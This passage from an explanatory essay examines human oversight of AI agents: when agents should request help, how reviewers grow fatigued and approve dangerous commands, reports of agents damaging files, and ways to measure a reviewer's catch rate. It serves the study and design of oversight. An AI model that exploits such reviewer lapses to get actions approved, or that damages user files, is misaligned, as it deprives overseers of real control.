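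An agent that requests help whenever a situation is unfamiliar may keep doing so after it has learned what to do. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, addressed this with AIM, a method that learns from the differences between the agent's actions and the expert's to predict when the expert would step in. The agent requests help less often as its actions come to resemble the expert's.

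The expert in their experiments was a trained program, not a person. After 2,000 steps of the expert's attention in a driving simulator, the agent trained with AIM completed 82% of its test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 61% for HG-DAgger. Cai and colleagues describe this as a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. But both methods used nearly the same amount of expert data in the driving test, so the improvement there came from what the agent learned from that data. The saving in expert effort is clearer in a simple maze, where AIM reached 63% success with about 400 expert steps and ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000.

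Neither method has an exact counterpart for language-model agents. A harness could sample several outputs for a step and ask for help when they differ, but this would miss mistakes that the model makes every time. An invoice agent that always matches payments by amount would produce the same match in every sample, so the harness would never ask for help. A predictor trained on the accountant's past corrections, as in AIM, could catch that mistake once the accountant had corrected it a few times.

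Checking on a schedule doesn't require such a predictor, but it finds fewer errors per check. Suppose the accountant can judge five of the 20 steps in a batch and fixes every error they see. Random checks find a quarter of the errors, which raises the share of fully correct batches from 36% to 46%. If the agent could pick out five steps that contained 80% of the errors, the share would be 82%. But only the random checks count towards the 570, because the error rate on flagged steps is a poor guide to the rate on the rest. It is sensible to spend most of the time on steps the agent flags and a fixed part on random ones.

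The schedule can also include actions that always need a person. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

### How people behave as checkers

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

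Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. The data are consistent with that but don't show whether experienced users catch more errors. Many interruptions were unrelated to a wrong step. Claude classified 32% of them as supplying missing technical context or a correction, and 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in the last months of 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

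Most correction seems to happen after the agent stops. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns but objected to the result after about 46% of their prompts. Half of the turns lasted 20 seconds or less, which left little time to interrupt. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic had found that Claude Code asks more often than people interrupt it, and *SWE-chat* doesn't explain the difference.

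People check least carefully when they have to approve many small actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect checker would approve 95% of the invoice agent's steps. A controlled test gives better evidence. Researchers replaced one request in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

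Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automated checks the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. But even a catch rate well above 13.6% would be a problem. If the accountant caught 13.6% of errors instead of 90%, re-running each rejected step until it was approved would make 39% of batches fully correct, compared with 36% with no overseer.

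Other evidence also suggests that agents make too many requests and tell the user too little in them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, often because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, because they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

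Even among developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. This was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). Developers who inspected the changes line by line approved several risky types of action less casually, perhaps because they had something concrete to examine. For the invoice agent, an approval request should therefore show the payment, the invoice and the resulting ledger entry side by side.

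The agent's competence also affects people's judgement. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into holes. The robot was on course to succeed in 25% of its attempts for half of the participants and in 75% for the other half.

| | Weak robot | Competent robot |
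|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

People gave the weak robot the benefit of the doubt and stepped in early with the competent one. The paper advises treating silence as a less reliable sign of approval when the robot is competent, but the rates in the table imply the opposite. About 26% of the weak robot's uncorrected attempts would have failed, compared with 1% of the competent robot's.

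The participants missed far fewer errors than the testers who approved commands. They could see where the shape was going, and even the competent robot was heading for failure a quarter of the time. An accountant who sees one wrong match in 200 is more like the testers.

A company can measure its own accountant's catch rate using the same method as the command test. The harness occasionally shows the accountant a deliberately wrong match, records the verdict, and discards the match before it reaches the ledger. About 20 of these are enough to distinguish a 90% catch rate from a 50% one. Spreading them over long and short sessions would also show how many verdicts the accountant can give before their attention drops.
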